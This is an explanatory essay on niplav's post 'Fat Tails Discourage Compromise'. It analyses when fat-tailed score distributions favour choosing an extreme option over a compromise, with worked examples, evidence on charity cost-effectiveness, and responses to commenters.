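# niplav's "Fat Tails Discourage Compromise": when to choose a compromise between two values and when to choose an extreme

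## What the post claims

*Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* is a short post that niplav published on 17 June 2024 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and decision-making, and on the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good with limited money and time. It is about whether someone who cares about two things should choose an option that does fairly well on both or one that does superbly on one and badly on the other.

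niplav's answer is that it depends on how the scores of the options are spread out. If even the best scores are only modestly higher than the ordinary ones, a compromise gets most of what is on offer. If a few options score many times higher than the rest, a compromise gives up too much, and it is better to take an option that comes top on a single value. The "fat tails" of the title are the few enormous scores.

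niplav writes under that username on both forums and on a personal site, and is also the author of *Iqisa* (2023), a software library for comparing forecasting datasets from different platforms.

### The set-up

The running example is wild animal welfare, meaning projects to improve the lives of animals that live outside human care. Each intervention gets a score for popularity, which is how much people will like it, and a score for effectiveness, which is how much it helps the animals. Each of these values is an axis, so one could plot every intervention as a point on a chart with popularity along the bottom and effectiveness up the side.

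niplav then assumes that "for some reason" nobody can convert one score into the other. A good deal hangs on this. Suppose a campaigner did have an exchange rate, and held that one point of effectiveness is worth three points of popularity. The campaigner could work out a single total for every intervention and take the highest. The winner might turn out to be a compromise or an extreme, but there would be no further question about which kind of option to prefer. Take the exchange rate away and the campaigner can rule out far less.

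We can still rule out some options, though. LessWrong's *Pareto Efficiency* page defines the economists' term "Pareto efficient" as an outcome where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. niplav applies the idea to axes instead of people. An option is on the Pareto frontier if no other option is at least as good on every axis and better on at least one. Here are five invented options, scored out of ten.

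| Option | Popularity | Effectiveness | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 6 | Yes |
| C | 4 | 4 | No, B beats it on both axes |
| D | 2 | 9 | Yes |
| E | 1 | 7 | No, D beats it on both axes |

Someone who wants more of both values has no reason to choose C or E. The test can't rank A, B and D against each other, because moving from one to another always gains on one axis and loses on the other. Most people would probably choose B easily. But B is an unusually good compromise, and niplav wants to know whether a set of options contains one like it.

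### Frontiers that curve outward and inward

The midpoint of a straight line from A to D on the chart has a popularity of 6 and an effectiveness of 5. B scores higher on both, with 8 and 6, so it lies beyond the line and the frontier curves outward, away from the origin.

Without B, option C returns to the frontier, since no remaining option beats it on both axes. But C scores only 4 on each axis, which puts it inside the line from A to D, so the frontier curves inward. Checking for Pareto efficiency wouldn't reveal that C is a bad compromise.

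Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, offers one way to see what is bad about it. His 2020 essay *Convex and Concave Dispositions* is about when to meet in the middle and when to commit to one side. The Waiter's Pad's blog post *Compromise or Coin Flip?* quotes the short version he gave in conversation with the interviewer Julia Galef. Buterin imagines two alternatives and a coin flip that picks one of them outright, and asks, "would you take the compromise or the coin flip?"

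Buterin's example of a coin-flip situation is war, where it is better to fight in one place or the other than to split the army between them. Galef's example is the time in college when she took two thirds of a course of antibiotics. The blog post gives the mathematical form as x², where the benefit of an effort is its square. An effort of 10 then yields 100 and an effort of 0 yields nothing, so a coin flip between them yields 50 on average, while an effort of 5 yields 25. If the benefit is instead the square root of the effort, the compromise is better, because the coin flip averages about 1.6 and an effort of 5 yields about 2.2. A varied diet is one of the blog post's examples of this second kind.

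The same test works on the table, where a coin flip between A and D gives an average popularity of 6 and an average effectiveness of 5. B is above both averages and C is below both. So someone who cares about average results can prefer B to the coin flip, and the coin flip to C, without deciding how much popularity a point of effectiveness is worth. This is much of the appeal of looking at the frontier's shape when the two values can't be converted into each other.

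Buterin's idea does not fit niplav's problem perfectly, because his compromise is a blend of the two alternatives, which one can always make. In niplav's problem, the compromise is a separate intervention with its own scores, and it has to exist before anyone can choose it.

The post also uses "concave" in two conflicting senses. niplav calls the options behind an outward-curving frontier a "convex set" and those behind an inward-curving one a "concave set". The first label fits the geometric definition, since a straight line between any two points in the region under an outward-curving frontier stays inside that region. But the frontier itself, read as a function giving the best effectiveness available at each level of popularity, is concave by the usual definition for functions. Buterin's terms apply to functions, so a "concave set of options" in the middle of the post is a reason to avoid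 compromise, while a "concave disposition" in its last line is a disposition to compromise. A reader who misses the switch will conclude the opposite of what the post advises. The terms "outward-curving" and "inward-curving" avoid this confusion.

### Normal scores, lognormal scores, and one of each

Which shape should one expect? niplav's proposal is to look at how the scores are distributed, and the post compares two distributions.

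The normal distribution, or bell curve, tends to arise when many small independent influences add up, and its extreme values lie fairly close to the average. If the men of some country average 175 cm in height with a standard deviation of 7 cm, a man tall enough to be one in a thousand is about 197 cm tall. A man tall enough to be one in a million is a thousand times rarer but only about 6 per cent taller, at about 208 cm.

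A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm has a normal one. This tends to happen when the quantity is the product of many independent factors. An intervention's effectiveness, for example, might be the number of animals it reaches, times the share of them it helps, times the size of the benefit to each. An intervention that does well on all three is far more effective than most. In a lognormal distribution with a median of 1, where the logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the one-in-a-thousand value is about 22 and the one-in-a-million value is about 116, more than five times as large.

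That is the sort of tail niplav means. Terminology varies here too. phat's *What Are Fat Tails?*, a page in the documentation of a statistics package, follows the writer and former trader Nassim Taleb in defining fat-tailed distributions as "subexponential" ones, whose tails thin out more slowly than any exponential curve. According to the page, some people call this whole class heavy-tailed and reserve "fat" for its most extreme members. The lognormal is in the class but isn't usually counted among those extreme members, so niplav's title uses "fat" in the looser sense.

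With those two distributions niplav considers three cases.

In *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, when popularity and effectiveness are both normally distributed, the simulated options form a fairly large Pareto frontier that curves outward. An intervention that offers "the best of both worlds" is then a justified choice. niplav suggests sterilising stray dogs or finding less painful rodenticides, which are unlikely to offend many people and plausibly do some good.

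When both are lognormal, the frontier curves inward, and niplav advises readers "to go in hard on only one" axis. The examples become much stranger. One is buying Brazilian beef, because its production destroys Amazonian rainforest. niplav does not explain the reasoning, which is presumably that most wild animals suffer more than they flourish, so less forest means fewer animals and less suffering. Anyone who accepts that could rate the purchase as highly effective, but hardly anyone would like it. The other example is a book of poetic short stories about the harsh lives of wild animals, which readers might love but which would do little for the animals directly.

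The examples illustrate the two kinds of choice, but they are not evidence about which kind is right, since niplav gives no scores for any of them. Both pairs also can't be good advice for the same campaigner at the same time, because the interventions are the same in both cases and only the belief about their distribution has changed. All of niplav's claims are conditional on what "we believe" about the scores.

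In the remaining case, popularity is normally distributed and effectiveness is lognormal. The frontier is again "pretty large", and niplav says it "almost looks linear". On a straight frontier, a compromise does as well on average as a coin flip between the extremes, so niplav concludes only that a good trade-off may still be possible. This mixture seems a natural guess for wild animal welfare, the post's running example, because there is a limit to how much the public can like a project and no comparable limit on how many animals it might help. If that guess is right, the post makes no firm recommendation for its own example, and niplav names no interventions for this case.

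niplav supports these claims with simulated plots and a link to the code behind them, but offers no proof. The text doesn't give the sample size or the parameters of either distribution, or say whether the simulation drew the two scores independently, so readers can't judge from it how general the plots are. A larger sample gives more chances of an extraordinary score. A lognormal distribution whose logarithm varies very little looks much like a normal one, so knowing only that a distribution is lognormal isn't enough to know how far the best options stand above the rest. And if popular interventions also tend to be effective, one option may score highest on both axes, which leaves nothing to trade off. For normal scores, *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* (2023), an essay about deciding which product changes to launch, reports a related mathematical result: when the effects of the changes on two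 outcomes are jointly normal, the frontier of achievable combined effects is exactly an ellipse, which curves outward.

### The barbell

niplav ends with two pieces of advice. People who think that heavy tails dominate in the things they care about "might consider" a barbell strategy, which means taking one or more options that each max out a particular axis. People who face thin tails can get most of the value they want by compromising.

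Taleb popularised the investing term "barbell" for a portfolio that holds very safe and very risky assets and nothing in between. niplav's barbell also has nothing in the middle, but its ends are different values rather than different levels of risk.

The phrase "one or multiple options" covers two different plans. The first is to take a single extreme option, which largely gives up on the other axis. Because niplav assumes that the two values can't be converted into each other, it is hard to say which axis to give up on. The second plan, taking one extreme option for each axis, avoids this problem and seems to be what niplav mainly meant. In the comments, niplav accepted as the same idea a proposal by Stefan Schubert and Lucius Caviola that donors split their money between a highly effective charity and a personal favourite.

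But splitting is possible only when the resource can be divided. If the scores in the table grow in proportion to spending, a donor who gives half a budget to A and half to D gets 6 points of popularity and 5 of effectiveness, which is the average result of the coin flip without the gamble. Someone who must choose a single project to run for the next five years has to choose either an extreme or a compromise.

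### A different use of the frontier

niplav lists one work as further reading, John Wentworth's *Being the (Pareto) Best in the World* (2019), an essay about careers and skills. Wentworth starts from the principle that easy routes to a large windfall do not stay open, because somebody will already have taken them. One way around this is to be the best in the world at something. This is very hard with one skill but much easier with two, since it only requires that nobody else be better at both. Wentworth's example is someone who knows both proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, and macroeconomic modelling. That person may be the best qualified in the world for problems that need both, while being well short of the top in each.

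There are a great many positions on the frontier. With a hundred specialties, only a hundred people can be the best in their field, but by Wentworth's rough count there are 10,000 pairs of specialties, a million triples and about 10<sup>30</sup> combinations in all. A position is worth less when others are close to it. A statistician who also knows gerontology gains little if one person with a similar mix of skills is slightly better at statistics and another is slightly better at gerontology. The skills also have to be useful together for solving problems that matter, which table tennis and sprinting mostly are not.

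Wentworth recommends the middle of the frontier, while niplav recommends the ends when tails are fat. These recommendations don't contradict each other, because the middle is valuable for different reasons in the two cases. Wentworth's polymath benefits from having a rare mix of skills, and would benefit less if many others had the same mix. A wild animal intervention's scores depend on what it does and how people receive it, and being the only one of its kind raises neither score.

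In niplav's problem, a single person chooses from a list of options and cares about two of their properties. The compromise is between those properties rather than between people, so the post does not involve scarcity, competition, bargaining, threats or fairness to either side. niplav also does not discuss moral uncertainty (how to act when unsure which ethical theory is correct) or mention AI.

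## Working out whether the scores favour a compromise

niplav relies on plots, but anyone with a spreadsheet can work out the shapes in them. The calculations below are not in the post. They use 10,000 options, and they assume that the two scores are independent, so that knowing an intervention's popularity is no help in guessing its effectiveness.

### Normal scores

Suppose each option's popularity and effectiveness are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest popularity among 10,000 options will be about 3.85. Because the scores are independent, the most popular option will probably be near average in effectiveness, so we can place it at (3.85, 0). The most effective option is likewise at about (0, 3.85).

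To find the compromise, we add each option's two scores. The total is also normal, with a standard deviation of √2. So the highest total will be about 5.44 (√2 × 3.85), and an option that divides it evenly scores 2.72 on each axis, which is 71 per cent of the best available score.

The even split is not special, because the density of two independent standard normal scores is proportional to exp(−(x² + y²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre. The cloud of options is therefore roughly round, and its frontier is roughly a quarter of a circle. Balkema and Nolde (2009), in *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities*, prove a general version of this. If a density falls away faster than any power of the distance, and its contours settle into a fixed shape, a large cloud of points takes on that shape. In their illustration, the edge of 100,000 points simulated from a slightly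 correlated normal distribution follows the predicted ellipse.

A real sample has a more uneven edge than the circle, because few options lie near the edge and there may be none exactly where a compromise is wanted. On average, only one option in 10,000 scores above 2.33 on both axes, which puts it in the top 1 per cent on each. The best-balanced option in a typical sample scores about 2.4 on its weaker axis, or 62 per cent of the maximum. This is still a good compromise, but slightly worse than the smooth curve suggests.

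### Lognormal scores and the barbell

Replacing every score x with e<sup>x</sup> turns the normal scores into lognormal ones with a median of 1. The spread of a lognormal distribution is usually given as sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, which is 1 here. The most popular option moves from (3.85, 0) to about (47, 1), and the compromise from (2.72, 2.72) to about (15, 15). The compromise now gets only 32 per cent of the maximum on each axis.

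Suppose a campaigner can divide a budget, and half the money gets half the result. Putting half into each extreme then gives (47 + 1)/2 = 24 on both popularity and effectiveness. The compromise gives 15 on each, so the campaigner can prefer the split without an exchange rate between the two. With normally distributed scores, the same split gives only about 1.9 on each, and the compromise is better.

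| Distribution of scores | Extreme options | Compromise | Half on each extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | (3.85, 0) and (0, 3.85) | (2.72, 2.72) | (1.93, 1.93) |
| Both lognormal, sigma 1 | (47, 1) and (1, 47) | (15, 15) | (24, 24) |
| Both lognormal, sigma 0.25 | (2.6, 1) and (1, 2.6) | (1.98, 1.98) | (1.81, 1.81) |
| Popularity normal, effectiveness lognormal, sigma 1 | (3.85, 1) and (0, 47) | (2.72, 15.2) | (1.93, 24) |

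A campaigner who has to choose a single project can still rule out the compromise when both scores are lognormal with sigma 1, as long as there is some fixed exchange rate between the two values, even an unknown one. On each axis, the average of the two extremes' scores is higher than the compromise's score, so at any exchange rate at least one extreme has a higher total than the compromise, though which one depends on the rate.

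Fat tails matter here because they lower the 99th percentile relative to the best score. With normal scores, the 99th percentile is 2.33, or 60 per cent of the best score, 3.85. Exponentiating both gives the lognormal equivalents, about 10 and 47, so the 99th percentile is only 22 per cent of the best. A commenter on the EA Forum version of *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, who applies the idea to projects for reducing biological risks, instead reasons that normal scores leave plenty of options that do well on both axes, whereas with lognormal scores the 99th percentile on one axis is very unlikely to be the 99th on the other. That is equally unlikely with normal scores, because exponentiating doesn't change any option's percentile.

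The last row of the table is niplav's mixed case. At a popularity of 2.72, the compromise has an effectiveness of 15.2, while a straight line between the two extremes gives 14.5, which fits niplav's impression that the frontier is nearly straight. Comparing the compromise with the split doesn't show which is better, because the split is more effective but less popular.

Near its effective end, though, the mixed frontier bulges outward, and an option there scores about 1 for popularity and 41 for effectiveness. A campaigner who picks it gets about a quarter of the best available popularity and loses only about an eighth of the best available effectiveness. So the mixed case does offer a good trade-off, but it is a highly effective project with some popular appeal rather than an even compromise.

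The frontier is also nearly straight partly because of the particular spread used. With sigma at 2, the most effective option scores about 2,200 and the compromise about 230, but the compromise would have to score about 650 to lie on a straight line. The frontier then curves clearly inward through the middle, even though popularity is still normally distributed.

### When many options can be combined

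The simplest way to combine options is to split a budget between two extremes. Tom Cunningham's *Thinking About Tradeoffs?* derives its elliptical frontier from a much larger set of combinations, because a company can launch any mix of product experiments. Cunningham assumes that an experiment's effect does not depend on which others the company launches, so the effects add up. If the average effect is zero, the ellipse has the same shape as the contours of the original cloud of experiments.

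Each point on Cunningham's frontier is a bundle of experiments, while each point on niplav's is a single intervention, so Cunningham's result doesn't prove niplav's normal case. Bundles favour an outward curve whatever the tails are like. Given two good bundles, a company with many small experiments can take about half of each and land near the midpoint between them, and it can usually improve on that by swapping a few experiments. In Cunningham's simulations, the frontier is egg-shaped even when the effects come from the Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails on both sides.

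This suggests a limit on niplav's advice. If a foundation funds hundreds of projects, the frontier for its whole portfolio can curve outward even when the frontier for single projects curves inward. The foundation might then reach a balanced result overall while funding mostly lopsided projects.

### The same frontier on a different scale

Exponentiating the scores doesn't change their order, and the test for the Pareto frontier uses only that order, so the same options are on the frontier in the normal, lognormal and mixed cases. Fill and Sun (2024), in *On the probability of a Pareto record*, state this for any strictly increasing rescaling of the axes.

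They also give a formula for the expected number of frontier options, which for two independent axes with no ties comes to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. If the options are lined up from most to least popular, an option is on the frontier only if it is more effective than every option ahead of it. The first option always qualifies. The second has a one-in-two chance of being the more effective of the first two, the third has a one-in-three chance of being the most effective of the first three, and so on. For 10,000 options these chances add up to 9.8, and for a million to only 14.4.

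niplav calls the frontier "fairly large" in the normal case and "pretty large" in the mixed one. If that means the number of options, it can't be what distinguishes these cases from the lognormal one, since all three have about ten. The options may simply be easier to see on a plot when they are not squeezed against the axes.

So the cases differ only in scale. A commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* argues that redrawing the chart with different axis ranges would change the advice.

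Multiplying all the scores for one value by the same positive number doesn't change whether the compromise falls inside the line between the extremes. If the campaigner multiplies every effectiveness score by 100, the extremes become (47, 100) and (1, 4,700), the midpoint becomes (24, 2,400) and the compromise becomes (15, 1,500), which is still inside the line. Adding a constant to every score doesn't affect this comparison either, but it does change the percentages. If the normally distributed scores averaged 10 instead of 0, the compromise would score 12.72 out of 13.85, or 92 per cent of the maximum. A percentage of the maximum is therefore informative only when zero means something, such as no animals helped.

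A non-linear rescaling, however, can change the conclusion, as the same commenter points out. Taking logarithms turns the inward-curving lognormal frontier back into the outward-curving normal one. Balkema, Embrechts and Nolde (2009) study this kind of transformation in general in *Sensitivity of the limit shape of sample clouds from meta densities*. It preserves how the two scores depend on each other, but it can turn a cloud of points with no definite edge into one with a clear boundary.

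The scores should be on a scale that measures what the campaigner cares about. A campaigner who thinks that helping 2,000 animals is twice as good as helping 1,000 should use the number of animals. One who thinks that every doubling is an equal improvement should use the logarithm of that number, which removes the fat tail. A fat tail in the raw numbers therefore favours an extreme only if the value of the options has a fat tail too.

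The choice of scale matters less to a campaigner who can divide the budget. If half the money gets half the result, the barbell delivers 24 units of each good and the compromise delivers 15. Anyone who wants more of both should prefer the barbell, whether they value the units or their logarithms. The scale matters much more to someone who must choose one project, or who is comparing the compromise with a coin flip. On the logarithmic scale, the coin flip averages 1.93 on each axis and the compromise scores 2.72.

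### How much spread is enough

As the previous section noted, a lognormal distribution with little spread looks much like a normal one. In the table, when both scores are lognormal with sigma at 0.25, the extreme option scores 2.6 on one value and 1 on the other, for a total of 3.6 if the two values count equally. The compromise scores 1.98 on each, for a total of almost 4, and also beats the barbell, which scores 1.81 on each. Following niplav's rule for lognormal scores would therefore be a mistake here.

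Taleb has called the lognormal "one of the strangest things on earth" for this reason. In a 2017 lecture at Darwin College, Cambridge, excerpted in the online notes *Fat Tails*, he says it is thin-tailed at low variance and behaves like a very fat-tailed distribution at high variance.

For 10,000 options on the smooth curve, the barbell overtakes the compromise when sigma is about 0.49, where the best option on an axis scores about 6.6 times the median. Gaps in a real sample favour the barbell, because they make a good compromise harder to find without affecting the extremes. If the best-balanced option has a normal score of 2.4 rather than 2.72, the barbell overtakes the compromise at a sigma of about 0.27, where the best option scores less than three times the median. As a rough check, a campaigner could therefore ask how many times better the best option is than a typical one. The compromise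 is probably fine if the answer is 1.5, but probably not if it is 50.

A longer list of options also strengthens the case for extremes, even when the distribution stays the same. With sigma at 1, the compromise gets about 48 per cent of the maximum when there are 100 options, 32 per cent when there are 10,000 and 24 per cent when there are a million.

### Why the exponential is the dividing line

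The normal and lognormal cases follow a more general rule, which is easiest to see with densities proportional to exp(−t<sup>a</sup>) for positive scores. A larger value of a gives a thinner tail. For two independent scores, the contours of equal density are the curves on which x<sup>a</sup> + y<sup>a</sup> is constant, and a large cloud takes their shape. An even compromise then scores 2<sup>−1/a</sup> times the maximum on each axis.

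When a is 2, as in the tail of a normal distribution, the contours are circular and the compromise's share is 71 per cent. When a is 1, the distribution is exponential, the contours are straight lines and the compromise's share is 50 per cent, the same as the barbell's. When a is ½, the contours curve inward and the compromise's share is 25 per cent. So tails lighter than the exponential favour a compromise, and heavier ones favour the barbell.

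You can check the exponential case without relying on smooth curves by rating each option by the lower of its two scores. The smaller of two independent exponential quantities is also exponential, with half the average. Among 10,000 options, the highest of these lower scores therefore averages 4.9, exactly half the average of 9.8 for the highest score on a single axis. The ratio is the same for a list of any length.

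A closely related idea in probability theory is the principle of a single big jump. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is very large. Taleb illustrates this with two people picked at random. If their combined height is 4.1 metres, each is most likely about 2.05 metres tall. But if their combined wealth is £36 million, a very uneven split, such as £35,999,000 and £1,000, is more likely than £18 million each.

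Compromise works the same way, with an option's two scores in place of the two people. The options with the highest totals do well on both axes when the scores have thin tails, and enormously well on one axis when the tails are fat.

Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, makes this precise by fixing the sum of two independent quantities and studying how it divides between them as the sum gets larger. For densities proportional to exp(−t<sup>a</sup>), the two shares become equal when a is above 1, and one quantity accounts for nearly the whole sum when a is below 1. When a is exactly 1, every division is equally likely, because e<sup>−x</sup> × e<sup>−y</sup> is e<sup>−(x+y)</sup>, which depends only on the sum.

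Lehtomaa also shows that the outcome depends on whether the logarithm of the density eventually curves upward or downward, not strictly on whether the tail is heavier than exponential. The density proportional to exp(−x + √x) has a heavier tail than the one proportional to exp(−x − √x), but the heavier one leads to equal shares and the lighter one to a single big jump. Both are very close to the exponential, so they only slightly weaken the rule as a guide for choosing interventions.

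Lehtomaa's test also explains what went wrong with the narrow lognormal. When the median is 1, the logarithm of a lognormal density curves upward only above a score of e<sup>1−σ²</sup>. If σ is 1, this threshold is the median itself, so half of all options score above it. If σ is 0.25, the threshold is about 2.55, and on average fewer than one option in 10,000 scores that high on a given axis, so the campaigner's list contains few, if any, options in the fat tail.

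## Checking the premises before choosing an extreme

The case for an extreme option has so far rested on simulated scores. Someone with a real list of projects needs to know whether its scores resemble the simulated ones, and several commenters on the post doubted that they would. Calculations below without a named source are not from the post or its comments. Most use the same list as before, with 10,000 options, a sigma of 1 and a smooth frontier.

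### The evidence for fat tails

In a comment on the EA Forum version of *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise*, niplav writes that the cost-effectiveness of charitable interventions appears to be weakly lognormal. niplav's broader hunch is that "charities are lognormal, markets are normal", but niplav admits having little evidence about markets.

There is a good deal of evidence about charities, much of it from global health. *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health* (Ord 2013) analyses 108 interventions from a large survey, *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The survey measures benefits in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, where one DALY is roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. The interventions ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. If a donor funded all of them equally, the best fifth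 would produce 80 per cent of the benefit.

In 2015 the economist Robin Hanson pointed to apparently contrary evidence from Eva Vivalt, who had presented the estimated effects of many development programmes at a conference. Their distribution was close to normal. Jeff Kaufman's blog post *Effectiveness* (2015) explains why Ord and Vivalt can both be right. Vivalt's figures were effect sizes, which measure how many standard deviations a programme moves some outcome. If improved stoves reduce chest pain by 0.51 standard deviations, their effect size is 0.51, whatever the stoves cost and however much chest pain matters. Ord's figures are benefits per dollar, which come from multiplying several such factors, so they can be lognormal even when each factor is normal.

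Benjamin Todd gives a similar reply in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), an article that gathers the available datasets for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. In the datasets he checked, dividing effects by costs widened the spread. So Vivalt's result is not evidence against fat tails in cost-effectiveness, though it would matter if one of the axes were an effect size.

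Todd found the same pattern outside health too. In the larger datasets, which include climate policies and American social programmes, the top 2.5 per cent of interventions were about 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median. Some smaller collections varied much less. The top 2.5 per cent of British school interventions were only 2.3 times the median, and the best of 19 tactics for raising voter turnout was 3.2 times the median. A campaigner's list may well be closer to these smaller collections, since it usually covers a single field.

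Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, tested which distributions fit the cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 interventions from the third edition of the health survey. A normal distribution fitted very badly. A lognormal fitted well, but so did a power law, which has an even fatter tail, so the evidence for a power law is weaker than the title implies. Dickens also simulated errors in the estimates and found that they make the tail look fatter than it is. The effect is small if estimates are typically off by 50 per cent, but at 100 per cent the true tail would be much thinner than the fitted one.

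Todd likewise expects the real differences to be smaller than the published ones. He guesses that the best measurable interventions in an area are roughly 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the mean. In a lognormal list of 100 options, the best one would then be roughly 3 to 20 times as cost-effective as the median.

Whether this is enough to favour an extreme depends on popularity, which none of these datasets measures. If popularity has an equally fat tail, the barbell overtakes the compromise when the best option is 6.6 times as effective as the median, and much of Todd's range is above that. But if popularity is normally distributed, the middle of the frontier falls inside the straight line only when the best option is more than about 57 times as effective as the median. Ord's uncorrected figure of 60 is just above that threshold, and Todd's range is far below it. Todd thinks the spread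 could be 2 to 10 times larger once we include interventions whose effects nobody can measure in advance, which would put some lists over the threshold. Still, a fat tail in effectiveness alone is a weak reason to rule out a compromise.

### Comparing the two values

The LessWrong commenter on *Fat Tails Discourage Compromise* who argued that redrawing the chart would change the advice also rejects the assumption that the two values can't be compared. The commenter argues that anyone who cares about both will end up weighing them somehow, and that even drawing them on one chart sets a scale for each.

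Stretching an axis can't make the compromise beat both extremes, as the previous section showed, but it can change which extreme has the higher total. If the two values count equally, the extremes at (47, 1) and (1, 47) tie at 48, and the compromise at (15, 15) gets 30. If effectiveness counts double, the effective extreme gets 95, the popular one 49 and the compromise 45. So the commenter is right that a campaigner who can fund only one project needs at least a rough exchange rate to choose between the extremes.

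The commenter's other point, that value may not rise in proportion to the scores, is a more serious problem for the post. Suppose the value of each score is its square root, so a project must help four times as many animals to be twice as good. The extreme is then worth 7.9 in total and the compromise 7.8, and if returns diminish any faster, the compromise is worth more.

Returns can also stop altogether. The commenter imagines a planner who would feel uncomfortable above a certain level of popularity. Public support may often work similarly, though less sharply, because a project needs enough of it to go ahead and gains little from more. If popularity above 10 is worth nothing, there is no reason to give up effectiveness to reach a popularity of 47. The most effective option with a popularity of 10 scores about 22 for effectiveness, and a campaigner who needs that much support should take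 it, even though the best project on effectiveness alone scores 47.

### Correlated scores and projects already taken

The simulated options had independent scores for effectiveness and popularity, but a competent team might make a project both more effective and better liked. If the logarithms of the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the most popular option scores about 7 for effectiveness instead of 1, and the compromise scores (28, 28) instead of (15, 15). The most popular option then totals 54 and the compromise 56, and the frontier between them is almost straight.

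Most of the argument against compromise then fails, though perhaps not all of it. A real list of options has gaps, and its best-balanced option would typically score about 21 on its weaker axis, while splitting the money between the extremes gives 27 on each.

A negative correlation has the opposite effect. At −0.5, the compromise scores only about 7 on each axis, while the split still gives nearly 24. Campaigners might face a correlation like this if the public dislikes the measures that would help wild animals most.

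Even if the scores started out independent, those of the remaining options may not be. Another comment on LessWrong notes that a frontier can curve inward because of "other people picking off the win-win projects in the top right" of the chart. This can happen without fat tails. If other funders had claimed every option in the list with normal scores that was more than 1.5 standard deviations above average on both axes, only about 45 of the 10,000 options would be gone, but the best even compromise left would score 1.5 on each axis, compared with 1.9 for the barbell.

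How much this matters depends on what the campaigner wants to do. Someone who wants to start a new project can't start one that already exists, but a donor can often still fund it, and then the compromise remains available.

### Recognising the best options

When tails are fat, very few options are worth going to extremes for. Kaufman drew 1,000 samples from a power law for *Two Distribution Graphs* (2016), and only 13 were more than five times the average. A campaigner who can't identify the few best options gains little from the fact that they exist.

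Rose Hadshar raises this problem on the EA Forum, using the example of projects that protect against biological threats. Some reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe), and others mainly reduce the harm from lesser outbreaks. Hadshar finds these benefits hard to compare and suspects that both are lognormal, so "Fat Tails Discourage Compromise" seems to recommend the best project on one or the other. But Hadshar doubts that anyone can reliably tell a 70th-percentile project from a 99th-percentile one. Someone who aims for an extreme may end up with a project that is mediocre on one value and irrelevant to the other. Aiming for both seems more likely to produce a project that is mediocre on both, which is slightly better.

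niplav replies with a simple model in which a person who is bad at choosing picks at random from the top 30 per cent on one axis. Such a pick would still be quite good on that axis and middling on the other. niplav also suspects that people who aim for both values don't manage to pick from the overlap of the two top groups, and instead get something that belongs to only one of them. Hadshar answers that if they can pick from the overlap, this looks like an argument for always seeking the best of both worlds.

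niplav offered to put numbers on the model but didn't post any. For independent lognormal scores, they are as follows.

| Random pick from | Share of all options | Average scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 30 per cent on one axis | 30% | (3.75, 1.65) | 5.4 |
| Top 30 per cent on at least one axis | 51% | (2.5, 2.5) | 5.0 |
| Top 30 per cent on both axes | 9% | (3.75, 3.75) | 7.5 |
| Top 9 per cent on one axis | 9% | (6.7, 1.65) | 8.4 |

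Hadshar is right that the overlap beats a random pick from the top 30 per cent on one axis. But the overlap is a much smaller group, and a person who could be equally selective on a single axis would do slightly better, by 8.4 to 7.5. The lead is larger, 48 to 30, when the campaigner can identify the very best options. With normally distributed scores, the overlap does better, by 2.3 to 1.8.

The choice therefore depends on how finely the chooser can judge projects. Someone who can only sort them into promising and unpromising should apply that test to both values, while someone who can look harder at one value and pick out its outstanding projects has a reason to specialise. niplav also suspects that people who aim for both values land anywhere in either top group. If so, they get a total of 5.0 and would have done slightly better to aim for one.

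Another way to model bad judgement is to suppose that the chooser estimates every score, but the logarithms of the estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the logarithms of the true scores. On average, the option with the highest estimate on one axis is then worth about 10 on that axis and 1.65 on the other, while the option that looks like the best compromise is worth about 5.7 on each. The totals are 11.6 and 11.3, so errors of this size remove nearly all of the extreme's lead.

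Errors in this field can be large. On the World Bank's *Development Impact* blog, Vivalt compared single studies with the average result for the same intervention and outcome. The median gap was a little under 50 per cent, and the mean gap was about 80 per cent.

Some mistakes are far bigger. In a comment on Dickens's post, Mo Putera recalls that the charity evaluator GiveWell found five errors in the spreadsheet behind a deworming figure in the health survey that Ord used. Correcting them raised the cost of averting one DALY from $3.41 to $326.43. Mistakes like this are especially harmful to someone looking for extremes, because they can lift an ordinary project to the top of the list. niplav suggests sampling several of the top options on each axis to guard against the "winner's curse", the tendency of an apparent winner to owe its place partly to a lucky error.

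Hadshar's last comment gives an example with three options. Portable air cleaners might do a lot against ordinary disease and little against existential risk. Installing far-UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light, in bunkers might do the reverse. Making far-UVC commercially viable might do fairly well on both. Hadshar thinks many people would choose the third option, and asks whether fat tails should change their minds.

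They shouldn't, if the scores really are like that. We can use the distribution to judge whether a good compromise is likely to exist before we have looked for one. Once we have three actual projects to compare, it is better to check whether commercial far-UVC beats the average of the other two on both values. Fat tails are still a reason to be suspicious of an estimate that it does, because an option that is outstanding on both values would be unusual.

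### Dividing the money

A donor who can't decide between two extremes can fund both. In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) suggest keeping one budget for doing the most good and another to spend however one likes, which niplav accepted as a barbell strategy.

They contrast this with what they call the "half-measure fallacy". Suppose the best charity working on a donor's favourite cause is 10 times as effective as the donor's favourite charity, and the best charity in the world is 100 times as effective. Moving the whole donation to the best charity for that cause achieves 10 per cent of what the donor could achieve. Splitting it equally between the favourite charity and the best charity in the world achieves about 50 per cent.

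The comparison is convincing if the donor values supporting that particular charity. It is less convincing if the donor wants progress on the cause, such as a cure for a disease that killed a parent, because the half-measure then produces 10 units of progress on the cause and the split produces only half a unit. A better barbell for this donor would pair the best charity for the cause with the best charity in the world, producing 5 units for the cause and 55 units of good overall, compared with 50.5 overall for the original split.

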